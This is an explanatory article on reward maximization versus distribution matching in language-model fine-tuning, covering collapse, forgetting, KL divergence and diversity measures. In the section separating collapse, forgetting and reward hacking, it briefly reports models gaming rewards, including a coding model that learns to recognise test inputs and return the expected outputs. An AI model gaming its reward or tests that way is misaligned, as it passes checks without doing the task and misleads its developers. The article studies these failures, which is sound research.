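# Distribution Collapse and Catastrophic Forgetting: Reward Maximization versus Distribution Matching in Language-Model Fine-Tuning

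## Language models, rewards and the distance between distributions

Fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to some purpose, such as politeness or correct arithmetic, through further training. A common method is to score the model's outputs and train the model toward higher scores. Training only for the score tends to cause two kinds of damage. In distribution collapse, the model repeats a few outputs even though many others would be acceptable. In catastrophic forgetting, it loses its broad distribution over ordinary text or its skill at other tasks. Distribution matching methods first specify how probable each output should be, then train the model toward those probabilities.

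A small experiment in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) shows the contrast. The researchers tried to make the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, write texts containing the word "WikiLeaks", which it produces in at most one text in ten thousand without fine-tuning. They trained one copy purely to maximize a score, which was 1 if a text contained the word and 0 if it didn't. That copy ended up writing text like "threatened to WikiLeaks and WikiLeaks vice president committee chair committee chair", with the last two words repeating to the end. Another copy, trained by matching, wrote news prose: "WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange has written an open letter to the US ambassador". *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), which introduced the matching method, had already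 reported similar repetition from a model trained on the score, which wrote "Wikileaks from Wikileaks from Wikileaks".

The garbled copy used the word in every text and the fluent copy in only 77% of them, so the garbled copy has the higher score. Why does the highest score come with the worst text, and what should training aim for instead? Both answers depend on the fact that a language model is a probability distribution.

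### A model as a distribution over texts

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · … · π(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x is a sequence of T tokens, and the bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, "committee" 0.001 after "The", and "met" 0.02 after that. The probability that a text begins "The committee met" is then 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.02, or one in a million. Lambert (2026) defines language models by the same product in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a prompt comes first, everything below holds for the possible completions of that prompt.

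GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the texts in the WikiLeaks experiment were 40 tokens long, which allows about 10^188 different sequences. Nobody can write out a distribution over that many texts, but sampling from it and computing the probability of a given text both take little computation. Sampling means drawing a next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Computing a text's probability in practice means adding the logarithms of its token probabilities, because their product is too small for a computer to handle easily. The training methods below rely almost entirely on these two operations.

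The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers (117 million of them in the smallest GPT-2) denoted together by θ. Training changes θ. The base model, π0, is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, and πθ is the model being fine-tuned. The two are identical at the start. The probabilities of all texts must sum to 1, so if fine-tuning raises the probability of one text, it lowers the total probability of the others.

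Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads:

H(π) = −Σ π(x) log π(x)

The sum is over all texts, and entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that always writes the same text has an entropy of 0, while one that picks among 1,000 texts with equal probability has an entropy of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

### Rewards and how training raises them

A reward function r assigns a number r(x) to each text. The expected reward is the average over the model's own output, with each text weighted by its probability:

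E[r(x)] = Σ πθ(x) r(x)

Averaging the rewards of sampled texts gives an estimate of the expected reward. When the reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward is the share of texts that pass, which was 1.00 for the garbled WikiLeaks model and 0.77 for the fluent one. Models with the same expected reward can differ in entropy. A model that always writes one particular sentence about WikiLeaks has an expected reward of 1, and so does a model that chooses evenly among 1,000 such sentences.

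Two sources of reward dominate current practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they prefer, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In training on verifier rewards, a program instead marks each answer 1 or 0, for instance by checking a final number against the known solution or by running tests on code. Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models trained successfully on verifier rewards.

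Verifier rewards have their own measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability c on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − c)^k. On a test of two problems, a model that always solves the first and never the second scores 50% at both k = 1 and k = 10. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time scores 30% at k = 1 but about 97% at k = 10. Pass@1 therefore measures precision, and pass@k at large k measures coverage, the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

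How can training raise the expected reward if nobody can list the texts? The usual method is the policy gradient ("policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for the model that acts). Its simplest form is an algorithm named REINFORCE, which also produced the "committee chair" model. Each round goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of texts from πθ.
2. Compute the reward of each text.
3. Change the parameters so that the log-probability of each sampled text rises in proportion to its reward.

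In symbols, each sample x contributes this change:

θ ← θ + α · r(x) · ∇θ log πθ(x)

The gradient ∇θ log πθ(x) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the log-probability of x changes as that parameter changes. The number α sets the size of the step.

This rule raises the expected reward because it follows an estimate of that reward's gradient. The expected reward is Σ πθ(x) r(x), and its gradient is Σ r(x) ∇θ πθ(x), since the reward does not depend on θ. The gradient of log πθ(x) is the gradient of πθ(x) divided by πθ(x), so ∇θ πθ(x) equals πθ(x) ∇θ log πθ(x). Substituting this turns the gradient of the expected reward into the average of r(x) ∇θ log πθ(x) over the model's own samples, which the rule estimates from the batch.

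The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so under this rule a reward of 1 pushes up the probability of every token in the text, including those that did not help earn the reward. The model also learns only from texts it produces itself. Korbak and colleagues used batches of 512 texts, and at GPT-2's original rate the word "WikiLeaks" would appear in at most about one batch in twenty. Until it appears, every reward is 0 and the parameters do not change. Once a text containing the word earns a reward, similar texts become more likely in the next batch, which makes further rewards more likely too.

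The estimate is noisy because a batch is a tiny sample of what the model could write. If two texts have rewards of 100 and 101, the rule pushes both up with almost the same force, and random variation in which texts were sampled hides the difference of 1, which is the only useful information. Subtracting a number B, called a baseline, from every reward before the update reduces this noise. With B at the batch average of 100.5, the update pushes the worse text down with a weight of 0.5 and the better one up with the same weight. A fixed B doesn't change the average direction of the update, because the average of ∇θ log πθ(x) over the model's samples is the gradient of Σ πθ(x), which is 0 because the sum is always 1. If B is the batch average, however, each text influences its own baseline, so the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. Lambert describes a variant that avoids this by leaving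 each sample out of its own average.

Suppose a verifier gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and the baseline is the average reward. If 3 of 10 answers to a problem are correct, subtracting the baseline gives the correct ones 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the wrong ones −0.3. If all ten are correct, or all ten wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. According to Lambert, many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. PPO and GRPO, two widely used refinements of the policy gradient, differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. PPO trains an additional model to predict it, while GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt. Both also limit how much the model can change on one batch.

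### The distance between two distributions

Describing how far fine-tuning has moved a model takes a measure of the difference between distributions. The standard one in this field is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions a and b it is

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(x) log [a(x) / b(x)]

KL(a‖b) is the average, over texts drawn from a, of the logarithm of the ratio of each text's probability under a to its probability under b. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is a distance only in a loose sense, because KL(a‖b) and KL(b‖a) generally differ.

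A case with only two outcomes is enough to show this. Let the outcomes be "the text mentions a woman" and "it does not", and let the target distribution p, the one the model should have, give each outcome a probability of 0.5. The model πθ mentions a woman in only 10% of its texts. Averaging over the target gives

KL(p‖πθ) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.51 nats

Averaging over the model gives

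KL(πθ‖p) = 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) ≈ −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.37 nats

KL(p‖πθ) is the forward KL, and KL(πθ‖p) is the reverse KL. The difference between them is clearer with more extreme numbers.

| Target: share mentioning a woman | Model: share mentioning a woman | Forward KL(p‖πθ) | Reverse KL(πθ‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |
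| 1% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |

In the first three rows, the model gives less and less probability to half of the target's texts. The forward KL grows without limit because it averages over the target's texts, and the model gives half of them almost no probability. The reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.69, because it averages over the model's own texts, which include almost none from that half. In the last row, the model often produces something that the target almost rules out, and the reverse KL is larger than the forward KL.

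For real texts, the sum has too many terms to compute, but it can again be estimated by sampling. To estimate KL(πθ‖π0), the drift of the trained model from the base model, we sample texts from πθ, compute the log-probability of each text under both models, subtract the base model's value from the trained model's, and average the results. An average of 7 nats means that a typical sample is about e^7, or 1,100, times as probable under the trained model as under the base model. The forward KL to a target is harder to estimate because it requires samples from the target, and usually no model exists yet that can produce them.

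### Two aims for fine-tuning

Reward maximization trains a model to raise the average reward of its own samples, with no other term in the objective. Distribution matching first defines a target distribution over outputs, then trains the model to reduce its divergence from that target.

A target distribution is easier to define in two steps. The first step is to choose an unnormalized target P, which gives each text a non-negative weight; the weights need not sum to 1. Dividing P by the sum of the weights, the normalizing constant Z, then gives the target distribution p = P/Z. For the WikiLeaks task, P(x) can equal π0(x) for texts that contain "WikiLeaks" and 0 for all others. Z is then the probability that a text from the base model contains the word, which is at most about one in ten thousand, and p is GPT-2's distribution restricted to texts that contain it.

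Standard RLHF doesn't fit either definition neatly. It maximizes a reward minus a KL penalty, β·KL(πθ‖π0), where β sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the base model. This penalty implicitly introduces a target distribution, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022).

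## Why maximizing expected reward ends in a degenerate distribution

Without a KL penalty or a target distribution, fine-tuning maximizes only the expected reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues argue that this objective leads to collapse even if nothing goes wrong during training, because the model that maximizes it writes only the highest-scoring text.

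### The argument from linearity

Expected reward, Σ πθ(x) r(x), is linear in the probabilities. Each text contributes its probability times its fixed reward, so moving a probability of 0.01 from one text to another changes the total by 0.01 times the difference between their rewards. This change is the same however much probability the second text already has, so there are no diminishing returns.

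The distributions over a finite set of texts form a simplex, which for three texts is a triangle. Each vertex is a distribution that gives one text a probability of 1, and all other points are mixtures of these. Expected reward is a linear function on the simplex, so it always has a maximum at a vertex, because moving probability to the text with the highest reward never lowers the expected reward.

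Suppose one text, x*, has a higher reward than every other. Moving probability from any other text to x* then raises the expected reward, so the only optimal distribution gives x* a probability of 1 and has zero entropy. If several texts tie for the highest reward, the optimal distributions are those that give all their probability to the tied texts, however they divide it. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* for verifier rewards, where the tied texts are all the correct answers.

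The argument applies to each prompt separately. The objective averages over prompts, and each prompt has its own distribution over completions, so the optimal model always gives the best completion for each prompt. A fully collapsed model can therefore give different answers to different prompts, but it answers any one prompt the same way every time.

Linearity doesn't fully explain the garbled WikiLeaks texts. Fluent and garbled texts with the word both score 1, so maximizing expected reward doesn't favor either. Repetition may be an easy way to get a high score. If a model writes the word with a probability of 10% at each of 40 positions, independently, at least one copy appears in 98.5% of texts. We have to look at the path of training as well as the objective to see which optimum a model ends up near and how long it takes to get there.

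### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. The first columns of this table show the base model's probabilities and the rewards. The expected reward, J, starts at 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.012 = 0.402.

| Response | Base probability | Reward r | r − J | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | −0.402 | −0.241 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.598 | 0.179 |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | 0.598 | 0.054 |
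| D | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.798 | 0.008 |

The optimal distribution puts all its probability on D, for an expected reward of 1.2. B and C earn nearly as much reward and together start out 39 times as likely as D, but their probability at the optimum is zero.

The last column shows how training begins. Let each response i have its own logit θ_i, a number that training can raise or lower, and let the model turn logits into probabilities by the softmax rule, p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j). (With a subscript, p means the model's current probability, not a target.) A small rise in θ_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_j at the rate p_i p_j. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the gradient of the expected reward:

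∂J/∂θ_i = p_i (r_i − J)

The bracket compares a response's reward with the model's current average, and p_i scales the result by how often the model already gives that response. D has the largest bracket but by far the smallest p_i, so B's logit rises about 22 times as fast as D's.

Following this gradient numerically gives the path below. Training time here is the learning rate times the number of updates, so at a learning rate of 0.4, a time of 10 is 25 updates.

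| Training time | A | B | C | D | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1.0% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 31% | 57% | 11% | 1.1% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 8% | 83% | 8% | 0.8% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 96% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.20 |

The model collapses onto B, and the best response, D, becomes rarer than it was in the base model. D overtakes B only after several thousand units of time. Anyone watching the reward would see it climb quickly to 1.00 and stay there, and would probably stop training long before D overtook B.

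D eventually wins because of a theorem that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Training with the exact softmax gradient always converges to the best action, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The constant multiplying 1/t depends on the lowest probability that the best action reaches during training, and it can be very large. Their example has three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training came close to the optimum within 100 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, it went toward the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

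*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) attributes the delay to the bad actions. In the four-response example, B's advantage over the average is 1 − J, which equals p_A − 0.2 p_D. B's logit therefore keeps rising as long as the model gives the wrong answer A more than a fifth as often as D. B's high probability barely slows this rise, while D's tiny probability makes D's own logit rise slowly. Mei and Osband fix this by giving almost no weight to updates from rare, worse-than-average actions. In the limiting form of their method, the time to leave the neighborhood of a wrong vertex grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. But the method still converges to a single best action, so it would bring the four-response model to D sooner without making it any more diverse.

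Real training estimates the gradient from samples, which doesn't remove the delay. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that the sampled version also converges to the best action, but it also gives problems on which this version stays near a worse action for a time inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. Batches are also small in practice. A batch of eight samples has about an 8% chance of containing D at the start, and about a 1% chance once D's own probability has dropped to 0.12%.

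In a real language model, texts share parameters instead of each having its own logit, so an update on one text changes the probability of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect as the inner product of two texts' log-probability gradients. When it is positive, rewarding one text makes the other more likely too. Among a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's correct answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, they found much stronger positive coupling between answers that used the same solution method than between answers that used different ones. I therefore take A to D as standing for methods or kinds of answer more than for exact strings. The competition in the toy model plausibly carries over to real models, though its precise times don't.

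### Equally good responses drift apart

B and C have the same reward, so moving probability from one to the other doesn't change the objective, but training still changes the ratio of their probabilities. Subtracting the two gradients shows that log(p_B/p_C) grows at the rate (p_B − p_C)(1 − J), which is positive whenever B is more likely than C and the model still makes mistakes. B starts out 3.3 times as likely as C. By time 10 it is 10 times as likely, and by time 1,000 about 90 times.

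*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives the same law for any two outcomes. It overstates the result by concluding that the outcome with the largest initial value of p_i(r_i − J) wins irreversibly, with its lead growing exponentially. In the example, B has the largest initial value, but D wins in the limit. Between tied responses, the lead also grows more slowly as the model improves, because 1 − J shrinks toward 0.

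A mode that gains probability slowly can still end up with all of it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed the average behavior of GRPO, ignoring sampling noise, and found that this eventually happens to the correct mode with the highest initial probability. Only an exact tie in the initial probabilities prevents it.

Sampling noise can make a model favor one correct mode over another even when both start out equally likely. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a model with 300 possible responses, 40 of them correct and divided evenly between two modes. The modes started with equal probabilities, and the model was right about 96% of the time from the outset. With 8, 16 or 32 samples per update, the modes' probabilities drifted apart, generally faster with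 fewer samples. In the limit of infinitely many samples, they stayed equal.

An under-sampled mode rarely recovers. Li and colleagues ran 900 further simulations, some with modes of unequal size, and called a mode under-sampled once its expected number of samples per update fell below one. This happened within 1,000 updates in 832 runs, and the mode recovered during the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those. The runs included a small KL penalty, so a weak penalty evidently doesn't rule the problem out. Recovery is rare because, as Lochab and colleagues explain, a response much rarer than one in K almost never appears among K samples, and a response that doesn't appear earns no reward.

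Diversity can keep falling even after the model stops making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* for a model that finds paths through a graph, where several next steps may be correct. Once the model gives no probability to wrong steps, the sampled counts match its current probabilities on average, so the expected change in every logit is 0. But the divergence from a uniform distribution is a convex function of the logits, so random changes in the logits can raise its expected value but never lower it. Without a KL penalty, nothing counteracts this loss of diversity.

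The proof assumes a reward of 1 for correct paths and no baseline. GRPO's baseline would stop this drift once every answer in a group is correct, because such a group produces no update, but it would not stop the drift before that point.

Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer on a random graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, it reached and kept 100% accuracy on its training pairs, while the number of distinct correct paths it produced fell to one per pair. Accuracy on new pairs declined as training continued. The loss of diversity did not lower the training reward, but it seems to have hurt generalization.

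Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on learning rate and answer length, training with GRPO or two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, will with high probability make a model concentrate nearly all its probability on one strategy per problem. They also prove that a given accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies. They argue that the conflict between this requirement and the concentration on one strategy causes the sudden drops in accuracy they observed late in training in both Qwen and Phi models.

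The drops are real, but the explanation is less certain. The minimum holds only up to a constant factor, and a model that goes from four methods per problem to one loses only a factor of four. A model with one correct method for every problem would still answer everything correctly. For the loss of diversity to reduce accuracy, some further mechanism is needed, perhaps interference through shared parameters.

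### Perfect exploration and a perfect reward

Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration doesn't prevent the collapse, though it affects which vertex training reaches and how soon. Training can get stuck on B because it rarely samples D. If it sampled all four responses equally often and corrected for this when estimating the expected reward, it would discover D immediately and could avoid the long stop at B, but the optimum would still be D alone.

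Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which cancels the factor p_i in the gradient. The stable distribution is then proportional to the rewards: 0% for A, 31% each for B and C, and 38% for D. On a grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the version with rescaled rewards covered all four. The rescaled version avoids collapse because it trains toward a particular distribution instead of maximizing expected reward, which makes it a form of distribution matching.

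Even if r captured human preferences exactly and D really were the best response, the optimum would be the same. A reward function scores one text at a time, but some things people want are properties of many texts together. For example, no score for a single biography can specify that half of all biographies should be about women.

In Rad and colleagues' analysis of verifiers that make errors, the quality of the reward determines whether probability moves to correct answers, but not whether it stays spread out among them. If the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, training drives incorrect answers out, and errors only slow this down. If it accepts incorrect ones more often, they take over. The researchers saw the same reversal when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward. Even with a flawless verifier,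 probability still concentrates on one correct mode.

### Is collapse a fault?

A degenerate optimum is not necessarily bad. If D is the best response, there is no obvious reason to want the model to give a different one 62% of the time. A chess player who knows the best move gains nothing by sometimes choosing another. If variety is valuable, the reward should account for it. Someone who wants ten different ideas could reward sets of ten ideas, which is more direct than keeping the model close to its original web text and hoping it supplies them.

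The first half of this objection is right for a fair number of tasks. If a user needs one answer and the reward can be trusted, it is fine to give the best answer every time. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for this view in translation and summarization. But the objection only justifies collapse onto D, and in the example the model stays collapsed onto B for thousands of units of time. Even someone who wants only D has reason to keep some probability on other responses until training has found it.

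The objection also doesn't apply when answers earn equal reward. A model that divides its answers between B and C earns as much as one that always answers B, so collapsing onto B doesn't increase reward. Spreading probability across correct answers can also be safer. Lochab and colleagues prove that if a change in conditions disables up to s of m correct answers, an even distribution keeps the most probability on working answers in the worst case, (m − s)/m. A model with a single answer may keep none. The result would not support an even split if one knew in advance which answers were fragile.

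The second half, putting diversity in the reward, is right in principle. Suppose the reward is the number of distinct correct answers in two samples, and the model gives B with probability q and C otherwise. The expected reward is 2 − q² − (1 − q)², which is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 1.5 if it splits evenly. This is no longer linear in the probabilities, so the optimum need not be a vertex. Both sides can therefore agree that a reward for single texts is not enough where variety matters, though they disagree about what to add.

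Diversity rewards are hard to get right in practice, and a model can score well on a measure of variety without being useful. Li and colleagues tested a method called DQO, which gives a response extra reward for differing from the others in its group. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, it raised the share of unique equations across eight answers from 0.44 under GRPO to 0.72, but average pass@1 on six mathematics tests fell from 24.8% to 14.7%, below the base model's 20.9%. With 1.5 billion parameters, pass@1 fell less, from 37.9% to 33.0%. The models were small and the settings mostly came from the original DQO paper, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

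Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to care about the whole distribution even when a user wants one answer. The first is calibrated uncertainty. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, a user can judge from those frequencies how far to trust it, and such estimates tend to be accurate for larger models. A collapsed model gives its answer with near certainty whether or not it is right. This is a real problem wherever people use the probabilities, but it isn't decisive, because developers could instead train a model to state its confidence and reward it for accuracy.

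The other reason is that some of the best ways of choosing an answer need many different samples. In translation, the single most probable output is often poor, and minimum Bayes risk decoding does better by choosing the candidate that agrees best with the others. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. If each sample is independently right 60% of the time, the most common of five answers is right at least 68% of the time, but five copies of the same answer are no better than one. I find this the stronger of the two reasons because collapse can lower the quality of even a single final answer, though it applies only if the developer has enough compute for the extra samples.

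The remaining disagreement is about what a language model is for. Korbak and colleagues object that reward maximization treats it as a policy that should choose the best action, when it is a generative model that should capture a varied distribution. A system that predicts what people would write needs the distribution that collapse destroys, but an agent repairing a program needs only one good repair. Most assistants do both kinds of work, often for the same user, so neither view fits every prompt.

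## How collapse, forgetting and reward hacking differ and are measured

Fine-tuning for a reward can damage a model in several ways at once. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that earns its reward by avoiding toxic content and ends up writing one nonsensical but harmless sequence. This model has four separate faults:

- Its probability sits on one output, although a great many harmless texts would be acceptable. This is distribution collapse.
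- It no longer writes the ordinary text that the base model wrote. This is catastrophic forgetting in the first sense, the loss of the base model's distribution over text.
- If it also answers an arithmetic question with the same sequence, it has lost a skill. This is catastrophic forgetting in the second sense, the loss of performance on other tasks.
- It scores perfectly with an output that its designers would not want. This is reward hacking.

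Collapse, forgetting and reward hacking can each occur without the others. Suppose a reward captures exactly what people want in a birthday poem, and the model answers every request with the same excellent poem. The model has collapsed on that prompt but is not hacking the reward, and it may be as good at arithmetic as before. A second model, fine-tuned on fiction, writes a thousand different good stories but now gets 17 × 24 wrong. It has forgotten in the second sense, without collapsing or hacking a reward.

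*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a case of hacking without collapse. A model received extra reward for using many different four-word sequences. On mathematics problems, it often earned this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its wording was varied, but not in the way the reward was meant to encourage. Hacking can also occur without forgetting. For example, a coding model can learn to recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs while keeping all its other skills.

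Forgetting in the first sense is harder to distinguish from successful fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to write only in French may be as varied as before, yet it has lost nearly all of the base model's distribution, as its developers intended. Such forgetting is a fault only where the change exceeds what the task requires. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* makes this precise by targeting the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all those that satisfy the requirement, so any further drift is unnecessary.

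The matching papers of 2021 and 2022 mostly use "catastrophic forgetting" in the first sense and measure it by the KL divergence from the base model. Research on continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks, uses the second sense and measures forgetting by retesting the model on earlier tasks. The two measurements can lead to different conclusions because KL on the training prompts does not directly measure how the model responds to other prompts.

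### Repetition in one text, across texts and across kinds of answer

Collapse takes several forms. One experiment in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* trained models to write text that a classifier would label "very positive". A model trained with REINFORCE wrote lines such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance", which repeat words but differ from one another. Another model's reward was the text's probability under GPT-2, counted only if the classifier accepted the text. All 10,000 samples from this model began "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Each sample is fluent and contains no repetition, so the fault is visible only when samples are compared.

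A model can also lose whole kinds of answer without repeating any wording. If it proves every theorem by induction but words each proof differently, comparing the wording will not show that it has stopped using other methods.

In *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025) found about 80 measures of diversity under more than 100 names in 188 papers. They borrow three dimensions of diversity from ecology and economics: variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items are divided among them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). Collapse is mainly a loss of balance, because a softmax model gives every text a probability above zero. Only three of the papers used a measure of balance alone, though 21 used entropy or a closely related measure, which combines variety and balance.

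### Measures of wording

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance" has seven words, five of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 5/7, or 0.71. The sentence about journalism has ten words, all different, so it scores 1. Korbak and colleagues compute the score within single samples, so it detects the first model's fault but not the second's.

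*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also uses the name Distinct-n, but it pools ten outputs to one prompt before counting. Ten copies of the journalism sentence would then score 10/100, or 0.1. A Distinct-n score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which texts were included in the count.

The score also depends on length, because common words recur as a text grows. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew texts of different lengths from one fixed distribution of words and found that Distinct fell sharply with length. A model can thus raise its score just by writing less. Their correction divides the number of different words by the number one would expect if all C words came evenly from a vocabulary of size V:

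V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]

The fraction (V − 1)/V is the chance that one draw misses a given word, so its C-th power is the chance that all C draws miss it. On one set of dialogues, the correction raised the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity from 0.42 to 0.62, though the comparison covered only ten systems. Real word frequencies are far from even, and Liu and colleagues found that the corrected score still fell with length on Twitter data.

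Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's samples are to one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine-translation metric that scores a text from 0 to 1 by how far its n-grams also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each sample using the others as references and averages the results, so identical samples score 1 and lower scores mean more diversity. It easily detects the journalism model's lack of diversity. It does not detect repetition within a text, since a sample that repeats "chair" and another that repeats "tree" share no n-grams. It also misses the similarity between the proofs by induction if their wording differs enough, and random strings of words score as highly diverse. The computation grows with the square of the number of samples, so 10,000 samples require about 100 million ordered pairs.

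### Measures of fluency and drift

Perplexity under the base model is the usual automatic check on fluency. For a text of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) · log π0(x))

A perplexity of 20 means that the base model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing evenly among 20. Garbled text usually has a high perplexity. But perplexity is computed separately for each text, so a model that always writes the same very probable sentence gets an extremely low score. Loops can also have a low perplexity, because a language model tends to assign a phrase a higher probability once it has recurred a few times. And a good text can have a high perplexity because it is original or uses rare words.

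The KL divergence from the base model includes the same information and adds the model's own entropy:

KL(πθ‖π0) = E[−log π0(x)] − H(πθ)

The first term is the average negative log-probability that perplexity also uses, but for the whole text instead of per token. Suppose the base model gives each of 1,000 sentences a probability of e^−20. A model that always writes the same one of them has a KL of 20 nats. A model that chooses evenly among all of them has the same perplexity, but its entropy of 6.9 nats lowers the KL to 13.1 nats. KL therefore also reflects diversity across samples, as *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* points out.

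However, a KL value does not show how much of the drift was necessary. A model that always uses a word found in one in ten thousand of the base model's texts must have a KL of at least log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, from the base model. If half of the base model's texts contained the word, the minimum would be 0.69 nats. A KL of 10 nats would therefore be nearly ideal in the first case but would mean needless drift in the second.

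The forward KL to the target avoids this problem, because its minimum is 0 whatever the requirement. Without samples from the target, researchers estimate it by importance sampling. They draw texts from another distribution q, the proposal, and weight each by P(x)/q(x) to correct for how often q produces it. The average weight estimates the normalizing constant Z, and then

KL(p‖πθ) = −log Z + (1/Z) · E[(P(x)/q(x)) · log(P(x)/πθ(x))]

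where the average is over samples from q. The precision depends on the number of samples and on the quality of the proposal, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

The estimate can fail badly when the proposal has collapsed. In the earlier prompt with four responses, A is wrong and B, C and D are correct. Let the target be the base model restricted to correct answers, so that P is 0.30 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.01 for D, and Z is 0.40. Suppose the model now gives B 99.7% of the time and each other response 0.1%. Its true forward KL is 1.09 nats. If we use the model itself as the proposal and draw 100 samples, there is a 74% chance that all of them are B. Each sample then has a weight of 0.30/0.997 = 0.301, so the estimate of Z is also 0.301. The two logarithms cancel, and the estimated divergence is exactly 0.

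Both matching papers reduce this danger by averaging the estimate of Z over the whole training run and by starting with the base model as the proposal, replacing it only when the trained model appears to be closer to the target. The base model is also a poor proposal when the requirement is rare. If one text in 10,000 qualifies, more than a third of batches of 10,000 samples contain no qualifying text.

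### Measures of meaning and coverage

Researchers compare the content of texts instead of their wording by turning each text into a vector, called an embedding, with a model that places texts of similar meaning close together. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) defines semantic diversity as the average of 1 − cos(e_i, e_j) over all pairs of embeddings, where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Two paraphrases should then count as nearly identical, but the accuracy of the measure depends on the embedding model. For example, two proofs of one theorem may have similar embeddings even if their methods differ, because they share most of their vocabulary.

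The average distance between pairs is also a poor measure of how many kinds of answer there are. Ten answers in two tight clusters of five, at a distance of 1 from each other, have an average distance of about 0.56, because 25 of the 45 pairs span the two clusters. Ten different answers that are all 0.56 apart have the same average. Researchers can count the kinds directly with a classifier that judges whether two answers are equivalent, which was the usual measure of diversity in the four-word experiment. Neither method checks quality, so irrelevant answers raise the score.

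Where a verifier exists, pass@k at large k checks quality. If training has removed the only method that worked on some problems, the model fails them even with many attempts. But one surviving method per problem is enough for a perfect score, so pass@k can miss a large loss of variety. Lucky guesses can also raise the score. On a test whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 63% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts.

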